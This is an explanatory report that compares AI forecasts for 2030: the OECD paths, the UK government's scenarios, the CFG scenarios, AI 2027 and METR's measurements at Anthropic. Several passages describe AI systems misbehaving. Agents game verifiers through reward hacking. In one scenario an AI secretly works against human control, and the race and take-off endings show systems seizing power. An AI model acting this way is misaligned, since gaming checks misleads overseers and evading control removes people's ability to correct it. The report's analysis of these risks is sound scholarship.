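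If progress continues at its recent pace, agents carry out professional projects that would take a person about a month, provided the work is entirely digital. People set the goals and limits, and agents work within them largely on their own. They learn on the job to some extent, by combining a large working memory with databases of key facts and regular retraining. This path resembles Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades. The case for it is that models have kept improving as their scale grew by many orders of magnitude, and the inputs can probably keep growing until 2030. The main objection is that continual learning, self-monitoring and creativity may be hard to achieve even with new methods. This objection is especially serious for agents, because an agent on a month-long project has to remember in the fourth week what went wrong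 in the first.

On the accelerating path, agents match or surpass people at cognitive work. They pursue broad strategic goals, revise them when circumstances change, and take on digital tasks of any length. The path resembles that of DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. Larger models and new ideas contribute to the acceleration, but automated AI research is the cause that distinguishes this path from the others.

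By October 2025, AI systems had found better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. Trials gave conflicting results on how much coding assistants helped. At Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, though they thought they were working faster. These trials measured individual programmers using early tools, so METR's November 2026 finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is much more direct evidence. Hobbs and colleagues note that faster programming might not speed up progress if compute or easy ideas are scarce.

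### Working out the software numbers

Hobbs and colleagues give each path a set of extrapolated time horizons for 2030. For software, they start from METR's estimate for GPT-5, 137 minutes at a 50% success rate, and a doubling time of seven months. (The text of their annex gives 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. Only 137 reproduces their results.)

The stall path ends at twice the starting length. On the slow path each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and on the accelerating path each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, the doublings take d, dr, dr² and so on. The time needed for n of them is the sum of that series:

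t = d(r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

The published figures match about 56 months of growth, from October 2025 to June 2030. On the continuing path, every doubling takes seven months, so there are eight doublings. On the slow path, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 1.3 times as long as the one before. The number of doublings, n, then satisfies 1.3^n = 1 + (56 × 0.3)/7 = 3.4, so n is about 4.7. On the accelerating path, the multiplier is 0.9, so 0.9^n = 1 − (56 × 0.1)/7 = 0.2 and n is about 15.3.

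| Path | Doublings by mid-2030 | 50% horizon | Figure in the paper | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | Just over half a day |
| Slow | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days | About a week and a half |
| Continue | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days | More than 14 weeks |
| Accelerate | 15.3 | About 90,000 hours | More than 1 month | About 45 years |

(A working week here is 40 hours and a working year 2,000.)

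METR's estimate for February 2026, about 12 hours, was already well above the stall path's final level.

On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Even an endless series of doublings would take only 7/0.1 = 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2031. The curve is already so steep in 2030 that the horizon grows about fortyfold between June and December. No real process can follow the curve to the end, and its value for any particular month of 2030 means very little.

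Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values would change the date. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. These dates are all consistent with a threshold of about 20 doublings from 137 minutes, which is more than a thousand working years. They therefore mark when the horizon would become practically unlimited, and on most of these curves agents would manage month-long tasks years earlier.

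The slow path's number is as arbitrary as the accelerating path's, and the two are not symmetrical. If each doubling took only 10% longer, to mirror the accelerating path, the horizon in mid-2030 would be about 164 hours, or one working month, which is how the paper describes the horizon of agents on the continuing path.

The definition of "continuing" matters just as much. The seven-month doubling time is the average since 2019, but METR had seen a faster doubling time of about four months since 2024. At that rate, 56 months would bring 14 doublings and a horizon of almost 19 working years, much closer to the accelerating path than to the continuing one. So if "progress continues" means that the most recent pace continues, agents would be much stronger than the OECD describes under that heading.

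Hobbs and colleagues repeated the calculation for other kinds of work, using less reliable data. Agents that operated a computer through its screen could only manage tasks of about 1.8 minutes, but that length was doubling every four months. On the continuing path, it exceeds a month by 2030, and agents no longer have this weakness. But METR, which supplied the data, had few examples of abilities with such short horizons and could not tell whether they would catch up or stagnate.

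The starting figure for science questions, 741 minutes, is doubtful for a different reason. The best models did almost as well on the longer questions in that test as on the shorter ones, and METR warned that it could not measure these models' horizons robustly. But it found no clear sign of slower-than-exponential progress in any field it examined. This is weak evidence against the slow path, at least up to mid-2025.

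### A month of round-the-clock work

The paper's "24 days" means 24 days of work around the clock. Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, the length of an average calendar month including nights and weekends, but their starting figure of 137 minutes is time that people spent working. Converting working time into 24-hour days makes the tasks look much shorter than they are. The continuing path's 585 hours would take a person more than 14 forty-hour weeks, and the slow path's "2 days" is about seven working days.

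Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours. By that definition, the continuing path passes one month in spring 2029 and reaches three and a half months by mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues stop their extrapolations at one month because they think the measure stops being useful beyond that. With a limit of one working month, the published software figures for the continuing and accelerating paths would both be "more than 1 month".

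The paper's written descriptions are more accurate than its numbers. "Hours to days" is a fair summary of 58 hours of work. For the continuing path, "roughly a month" is less than a third of the extrapolated horizon, but that horizon assumes that agents fail half the time, while the paper describes them as highly reliable. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was 26 minutes, and eight doublings bring that to 111 hours, or not quite three working weeks. A month falls between the 50% and 80% horizons, and is a reasonable round figure if "high reliability" means a success rate not much above 70%.

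### What the experts expected

The interviewed experts mostly expected AI performance by 2030 to match the slow and continuing paths, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some, that range included the accelerating path or even superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades, and some thought a stall plausible. Hobbs and colleagues do not report how many experts held each view, and a count from nine interviews would be weak evidence.

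The experts expected fast progress in mathematics, programming and other structured reasoning, and in agents that carry out complex workflows on a computer. They expected slower progress on open-ended and highly social tasks, where mistakes accumulate and much of the necessary knowledge is never written down. They disagreed about whether gains in short reasoning problems would extend to long-term planning in changing conditions. Several differences between the paths reflect that disagreement, because an agent needs such planning to work for a month without supervision.

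The experts also pointed out that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice. A developer could build an agent that asks for approval at every stage even if it could work without it, so an observer in 2030 might see closely supervised agents and wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

### The paths in the International AI Safety Report

The four paths reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. Bengio writes in the foreword that the report drew on new OECD research to give policymakers more specific scenarios. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the paths with their causes and historical parallels, but leave out the indicator scores, the variants and the table of extrapolated task lengths. They also compare agents to useful assistants if progress slows, expert collaborators if it continues, and human-level remote workers if it accelerates.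 These comparisons are easier to remember than the scores, but "remote worker" suggests someone who can do a whole job, and the extrapolation behind that path concerns separate software tasks.

The same chapter projects that, on the current trend, AI will complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. These are shorter than the month-long tasks of the continuing path because the projection uses an 80% success rate. The 111 hours calculated above come to about 14 eight-hour days, so both figures are consistent with a seven-month doubling time.

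The report's use of the scenarios also isn't independent confirmation of them, because the report and the OECD paper share contributors. Seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed had roles in the report. Bengio chaired it, and Heintz, Jennings, Leavy, Ramchurn, Russell and Soto were senior advisers. Hobbs and colleagues also thank the report's writing team for their input.

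## The UK government's five scenarios and three capability trajectories

The OECD's paths cover only what the best AI systems can do. The UK's Government Office for Science also considers who controls these systems, how safe they are, how much people use them and what happens to jobs. Its scenarios are for civil servants who plan for hospitals, schools or the armed forces. These planners might face very different problems in two futures with equally capable AI.

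### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

Staff at the Government Office for Science wrote the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: AI capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Critical uncertainties are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and that nobody can settle in advance.

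The UK government described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of five uncertainties. For capability, the low outcome was gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight. The high outcome was an early artificial general intelligence that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. Combining the outcomes for all five uncertainties gives 2^5 = 32 possible futures.

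The office narrowed these 32 futures down with morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes and removing the incoherent ones. People can compare outcomes two at a time rather than judge each future as a whole. Five uncertainties form ten pairs with four combinations each, so this takes 40 judgements. Rejecting one pair of outcomes, such as heavy use of very unsafe AI, would remove eight futures, since the other three uncertainties have 2^3 = 8 possible combinations. Thirteen futures remained, and the experts' vote reduced them to five.

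The procedure makes people consider combinations they might not have thought of, but it relies on judgements that can quickly become outdated. The experts thought that heavy use fitted best with safe systems, because people avoid what they don't trust. None of the five scenarios combined heavy use with very unsafe AI. The 2026 edition includes a scenario that does, in which an arms race pushes governments and companies to adopt AI before it is safe.

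The capability levels became outdated even faster. In the lowest case, AI Disappoints, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents. By February 2026, METR's estimate of the software time horizon was already 12 hours. In one of the two highest cases, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a system can work on the same task for several days or weeks. The lowest case in the new edition includes software tasks that would take a skilled person days. The comparison is loose because one measure is how long a system works and the other is how long a person would need, but the new edition's capability levels are clearly higher.

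The office also showed the first scenarios to 32 members of the public, who liked "AI Disappoints" best because it frightened them least.

### What changed in June 2026

The Government Office for Science kept the five uncertainties, renamed some, and added a sixth, labour displacement. This had been part of the uncertainty about use, which mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. The office also moved limits on computing power and data from ownership to capability, because they mainly affect how fast AI improves.

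Staff rewrote the evidence from scratch and held workshops with 13 departments and public bodies, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. One was Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a leading developer of the kind missing from the OECD's interviews. Another was Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper. His co-author Dexter Docherty had advised on the first British edition. Because the two official sets share contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view.

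The office adapted four of the earlier scenarios and wrote a new one, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Augmented Growth replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which powerful open-source agents cause accidents and help criminals. The office merged that story into Take-Off, its most extreme scenario. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations, but the office does not report narrowing them through a new round of elimination or voting. Morphological analysis therefore supports the current set only indirectly.

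### Three trajectories for capability

The five scenarios share three capability trajectories. The slowed trajectory corresponds to a gradual scenario, the continued trajectory to a continuation scenario, and the take-off trajectory to a rapid scenario.

| Trajectory | Capability score | AI in 2030 compared with people | Length of tasks in software and similar fields | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
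| Slowed | 1 | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Days | Shortages of compute and specialised data, limits of current model designs |
| Continued | 3 | As good as an average person at most cognitive tasks | A month or longer | Larger models, better algorithms and scaffolds |
| Taken off | 5 | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Any length | The same, plus automated AI research |

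The trajectories also differ in how much office and research work AI can take over and in whether robots can work outside controlled settings such as factories.

The capability scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that the office considers plausible for 2030. The office considers a complete standstill implausible, so even a score of 1 includes some progress. At that score, AI is more reliable than in 2026, learns a little while in use, and can deal with other people on a user's behalf. It still can't work unsupervised for long, and skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended tasks. A department that wants to know what happens if agents stay roughly as they are has to use the OECD's stall path instead.

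In both scenarios built on the slowed trajectory, progress slows only after 2028, which is hard to reconcile with tasks of "days". If the 50% time horizon kept doubling every seven months from February 2026 to the end of 2028, it would grow from 12 hours to about 350 hours, or two working months, before the slowdown began. The office may mean tasks that agents complete reliably, but it gives no success rate. It also warns that the trajectories draw on several kinds of evidence and do not extrapolate any single benchmark, so the task lengths are best read as rough illustrations.

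Continued progress differs from a take-off mainly in how well automated AI research works. On the continued trajectory, agents do a large share of this research, but each gain is harder to get because compute and good data are scarce. In a take-off, better AI speeds up the research enough to start a rapid cycle of self-improvement. The office thinks full automation would probably require AI to produce original ideas and master tasks whose results are hard to check. Otherwise, human decisions would become the bottleneck, even if AI did all the other work.

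No scenario has a capability score of 2 or 4, so the set jumps from AI that matches an average person at most tasks to AI that beats experts at nearly all of them. A world in which AI outperforms lawyers and accountants but not surgeons or diplomats would fall between the two.

### How the same AI leads to different outcomes

The office scores each scenario on all six uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Distribution and access | Security | Global cooperation |
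|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(A high score for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers, and a high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete and the best systems are widely available. An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for distribution, but the scenario itself has 3.)

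The descriptions of AI's abilities in Slow Burn and Open Frontier are worded almost identically. In Slow Burn, employers worry about reliability, legal liability and public opposition, so they limit what agents may do. AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century. It adds little to economic growth, and the job losses fall mainly on junior staff.

In Open Frontier, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, come close to the best proprietary ones. Businesses can fit AI to their own needs at very little cost, and they often give it more autonomy. AI spreads about as fast as the internet did in the early 2000s. Productivity rises considerably, and firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and hostile states can use the same models, and attackers generally stay ahead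 of defenders. AI is about equally capable in 2030 in these two scenarios.

AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff drastically. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s.

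In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Large and sudden job losses begin in 2029, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer spending so much that they cancel almost all of the growth economists would expect from such advanced AI. Much of the profit also goes to American companies. More adoption therefore leaves the British economy worse off than in Augmented Growth.

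In Take-Off, unemployment is higher still, but the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom because wealthy asset owners spend heavily on luxuries and businesses invest in AI. Mass job losses can therefore accompany weak or very fast growth, depending on the economic assumptions. The office presents these mechanisms as assumptions and says more detailed analysis is under way, partly at a planned AI Economics Institute. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have since launched the institute, as Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) reported in July.

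### What the design leaves out

The office gives no probabilities because, it argues, deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk, and collecting more data or calculating odds cannot resolve it. That is a reasonable argument against ranking the scenarios, but departments still have to decide how much to spend preparing for each one. A cheap precaution may be worth taking against all five, but one that costs £1 billion and helps only in Take-Off makes sense only if Take-Off is likely enough. Officials making that choice will end up using their own probability, perhaps without writing it down.

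Leaving out new UK government policy also makes the scenarios less realistic. The Government Office for Science admitted in its first edition that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, protesters fill the streets and AI is the decisive political issue, but no British government responds. This is useful for testing a policy but makes the scenario a poor guide to what would happen. Foreign governments do act. In Take-Off, for example, the US government brings the leading American companies into a partnership that controls access to the best systems.

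The scenarios assume that better systems will be used more because they are more reliable and people trust them more, which also narrows the set. No scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score below 4, so none describes a world in which AI could do most remote work but employers barely use it. The first edition came close with Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but that scenario was merged into Take-Off.

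The omission matters because adoption is still low. The Government Office for Science reports that in 2026 about one British firm in four used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. The high-adoption scenarios also require computing power to keep growing exponentially, AI to become much cheaper than human workers, and the UK to keep its access to foreign models. If any of these conditions fails, adoption could stay low however good the systems are, and fewer people would lose their jobs.

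### How departments use the scenarios

Backcasting is one of three exercises the office recommends. Officials describe a future they want and work backwards from 2030 to the present, noting what would have to happen at each point and which steps they control. None of the scenarios is meant as a goal, so officials usually have to write the preferred future themselves.

Testing against shocks means asking what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. For example, officials might ask what they would do if the big technology companies fell behind the frontier and never caught up.

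In policy stress testing, officials take one proposal through every scenario. They ask what would make it easier or harder to carry out, whether people would consider it a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or change now. Suppose a hospital plans to hand its appointment bookings to an agent from a single American supplier. In Augmented Growth, it could choose among several suppliers, though it might not get all the computing power it wanted. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and could dictate the price. In Take-Off, the leading AI system secretly works against human control. A contract that let the hospital change supplier, and a booking system that staff could run without AI, would help to some extent in all three scenarios, so the hospital could justify both without knowing which one to expect.

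The Department of Health and Social Care has carried out a larger exercise of this kind. It assumed high AI capability because it saw the important question for health and care as how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI and capture its value. It kept access, security, adoption and global cooperation as uncertainties but redefined them for health and care. Adoption, for example, included whether using AI would build British capability or tie the health system to one company's platform. Global cooperation partly covered whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it.

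The department then chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to test the system under more extreme conditions. It compared how ready the system was in each scenario, who would capture the value, and how competitive the UK would be. It also looked at the effects on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equality. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them. It then coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and revised the scenarios. The office's account doesn't report what the department concluded about any particular policy.

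Fixing capability at a high level saved effort and let the department focus on what it can influence, but it removed some useful tests. Without Slow Burn, the department could not see what would happen if it trained fewer administrators because it expected to use agents, and the agents then needed constant supervision. Dropping Open Frontier removed the scenario in which cheap, widely available models lead to frequent attacks on critical infrastructure, a serious concern for hospitals. The department had called the depth of adoption uncertain, but the three remaining scenarios all score 4 or 5 for adoption. Unless it varied this in its own versions, it did not test its plans against low adoption. Even in Augmented Growth, around half of businesses have adopted AI, roughly twice the British share in 2026.

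## Two narrated accounts of gradual and rapid growth

The OECD and the Government Office for Science mostly describe what the world looks like in 2030 on each path. Two other groups wrote year-by-year stories with invented companies, accidents and political decisions. These stories put events in dated order and give a cause for each one, so readers can check the early chapters before the later dates arrive.

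### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by two variables. The first is whether automated AI research drives fast growth towards fully autonomous agents or progress levels off, leaving narrower systems. The second is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI.

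| Scenario | Pace | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | A bright winter: modest AI becomes cheap and widely available | Decentralised mayhem: hackers misuse freely available agents |
| Big AI | Gradual | The agent economy: digital workers drive growth | Silicon blackmail: a few firms grow too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Diplomacy | Fast | Licensed utopia: progress continues under control | Unstable pause: competition restarts the race |
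| Arms race | Fast | Hot war: an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips | A lasting standoff between rival powers |
| Take-off | Fast | Loss of control: AI systems try to consolidate power | Multipolar world: many developers compete |

The two variables simplify a longer procedure. CFG began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions give 2^9 = 512 possible futures. Staff then used morphological analysis, as the British office had in 2023, to discard combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out a US–Chinese arms race without automated AI research, which removed 128 of the 512.

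CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered the misuse cases more relevant to policy. It did not think the omitted futures were unlikely, so the number of bad endings in the set does not show how likely a bad ending is. CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it.

About 20 experts from universities, civil society and government commented on drafts between September 2024 and April 2025. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict. The standoff became an alternative ending after experts argued that rival states might act more cautiously. But the experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, and Hobbs and Docherty of the OECD paper also contributed. The works' agreement that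 automated AI research is the main cause of rapid growth therefore partly repeats the views of the same people.

### How progress stalls in the Plateau scenario

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data because they have already used most of the high-quality text on the internet, and generating artificial data is expensive and ineffective. They turn to trial-and-error learning, in which a program called a verifier grades each attempt. A verifier might check a calculation or confirm that an agent has placed the right online order.

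This works very well for narrow tasks, but every field needs its own verifier. Developers have coding agents write these verifiers, which are easier to fool. Agents learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the task, so their scores rise without them becoming more useful. Meanwhile, a trade war makes data centres more expensive, and investors lose patience. By late 2026, progress has largely levelled off.

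The Plateau scenario splits into two endings in 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI stakes everything on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In "A bright winter", the new agent is only slightly more reliable. AI shares collapse, but small, cheap models keep spreading and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and ends the plateau, and a rival soon releases the weights of a comparable model. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards in December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments.

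In the story, agents stagnate in late 2026, but METR's measurements that autumn showed that the best agents could do about a working week of software work. The story's explanation for the stagnation has been more accurate than its timing. Reward hacking is common enough that METR has to correct its scores for it, and agents remain much weaker at work that no program can grade. Learning from verifiers may therefore still level off in open-ended work, even though it did not in software.

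Compute explains only part of the difference between Plateau and Take-off. In CFG, the largest training run at first grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows sooner in Plateau. Both rates are below the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI considered feasible until 2030. The scenarios differ more in how much AI contributes to research. CFG expresses this as a score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks from METR, where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong expert's solution. The best agent of 2024 scored 0.75. The score rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and usually by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. Agents would reach 1.5 in three years at 0.25 a year, and in seven and a half years at 0.1. In Take-off, progress accelerates sharply after agents reach 1.5. CFG describes the figures as illustrations of the stories, so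 they are not evidence for either pace.

### The chain of milestones in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the rapid case in much more detail. They tried to predict accurately rather than cover a range of useful possibilities. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems mainly to build better ones.

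| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
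| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best people | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The multiplier in the last column compares the pace of algorithmic progress with what human researchers would achieve without AI. To date each step, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long it would take people alone, then divided by the multiplier. They estimated that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take people about four years. That becomes almost ten months at 5 times the speed and about two months at 25 times. Because the multiplier rises during the step, the result is roughly five months. The next two steps, at about 19 and 95 years of human work, take three to four months and about two months, respectively, so the three steps together cover more than a century of human research in less than a year.

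The dates are only as reliable as the estimates used to produce them. No one has seen research run at 250 times its normal speed or can test how long unaided people would need to build a superintelligence.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development and loses control of its systems, with fatal results for humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, added to show a more hopeful outcome, it returns to systems that people can oversee better.

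### How automated research feeds back on itself

The OECD's accelerating path and the British Take-Off scenario depend on the same feedback loop. Researchers use AI to write code and run experiments, so they find improvements sooner. They build those improvements into the next model, which can then do more of the research.

A large gain in researchers' productivity produces a much smaller gain in the speed of progress. One reason is that models also improve because developers train them with more compute, and better research assistants do not build data centres. Another is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra works through both effects, and a simplified version of her reasoning fits into two formulas:

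a = √L

s = (1 + a)/2

Here L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour, a is the resulting speed of algorithmic progress, and s is the speed of progress overall. The square root follows from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally and that compute for experiments grows no faster than before. The second formula assumes that half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from larger training runs.

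| Labour multiplier | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Months for a normal year's progress | Months if experiments needed no compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.24 |

AI therefore has to multiply researchers' labour by about nine to double the overall pace. With a multiplier of 100, a year's progress would take two months, instead of the week it would take if no experiments were needed.

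Whether the loop accelerates also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The first three generations then take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 months in total instead of 36. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, each one takes 12 months, and progress doesn't speed up even though AI does more and more of the work.

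Training also takes time, and an improvement in software has no effect until developers have trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026. The change lowered the model's estimated probability of very fast take-offs.

### The models behind the dates, and their critics

The story came with a separate forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. Part of it extended METR's time horizon trend, assuming that each doubling might take less time than the last. That part drew the sharpest technical criticism, from the pseudonymous writer titotal, who found little justification for such a curve in theory or data.

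On such a curve, as on the OECD's accelerating path, the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date that does not depend on the current horizon. If the doubling time starts at five months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling, that date is 50 months away, whether agents can manage one minute of work today or one day. The date depends mainly on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure well.

Lifland argued in defence that an AI able to do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve must bend upwards somewhere if such an AI is possible. This is a fair argument that the trend will steepen eventually, but not that it will do so before 2030. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself listed "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows which time horizon amounts to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and disagreement about the curve's shape leads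 to very different dates.

It now gives most weight to a different measure, the factor u by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. The simple version assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u0 − 1) × 2^(t/d)

The target is an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current speed-up of 2, a target speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

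The starting value is very uncertain. A small METR trial gave 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound; the trial probably attracted people who expected little help from AI. With that value and the same doubling time, the date moves to spring 2030. An April survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With that value and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the survey data also suggest, the date moves to mid-2027. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the survey because readers could not tell what it had asked or how long people had spent answering.

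The project also tried a third method, extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level that full automation of coding would bring. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for all of them. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

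FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the original forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, partly because it thought a company with a profitable product might put its effort into customers instead of automated research. The model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not thought of.

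### Later, then earlier

The title misled many readers about what the authors expected. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but they put more than half of the probability on later years. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year often falls well before its median.

| Forecast made | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
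| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all authors) |

When the forecasters pushed their dates back in the winter, newspapers reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It also quoted a post by Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of that delay for Kokotajlo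 within about three months. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that Lifland's median had moved by a similar amount.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, calculated how fast each measured quantity had moved relative to the story's predictions. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse indicator. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

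By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They had dropped some older predictions, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the two grades are not strictly comparable. The story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was mostly accurate, but the section on mid-2026 was not. In the story, China merges its AI companies into a national project, and OpenBrain can protect itself against professional criminal groups. The authors saw no sign of such a merger and judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level of security. They were right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind; the actual gap was about seven months.

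The authors graded their own predictions, so they had an interest in the result, but they published their misses as well as their hits. At first, they found that events were moving a good deal more slowly than in their story.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most public estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research came from surveys, small trials and guesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own records. From mid-August to late October, METR staff examined scores for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

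METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

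Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the acceleration is not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the higher figure could still be right for Anthropic.

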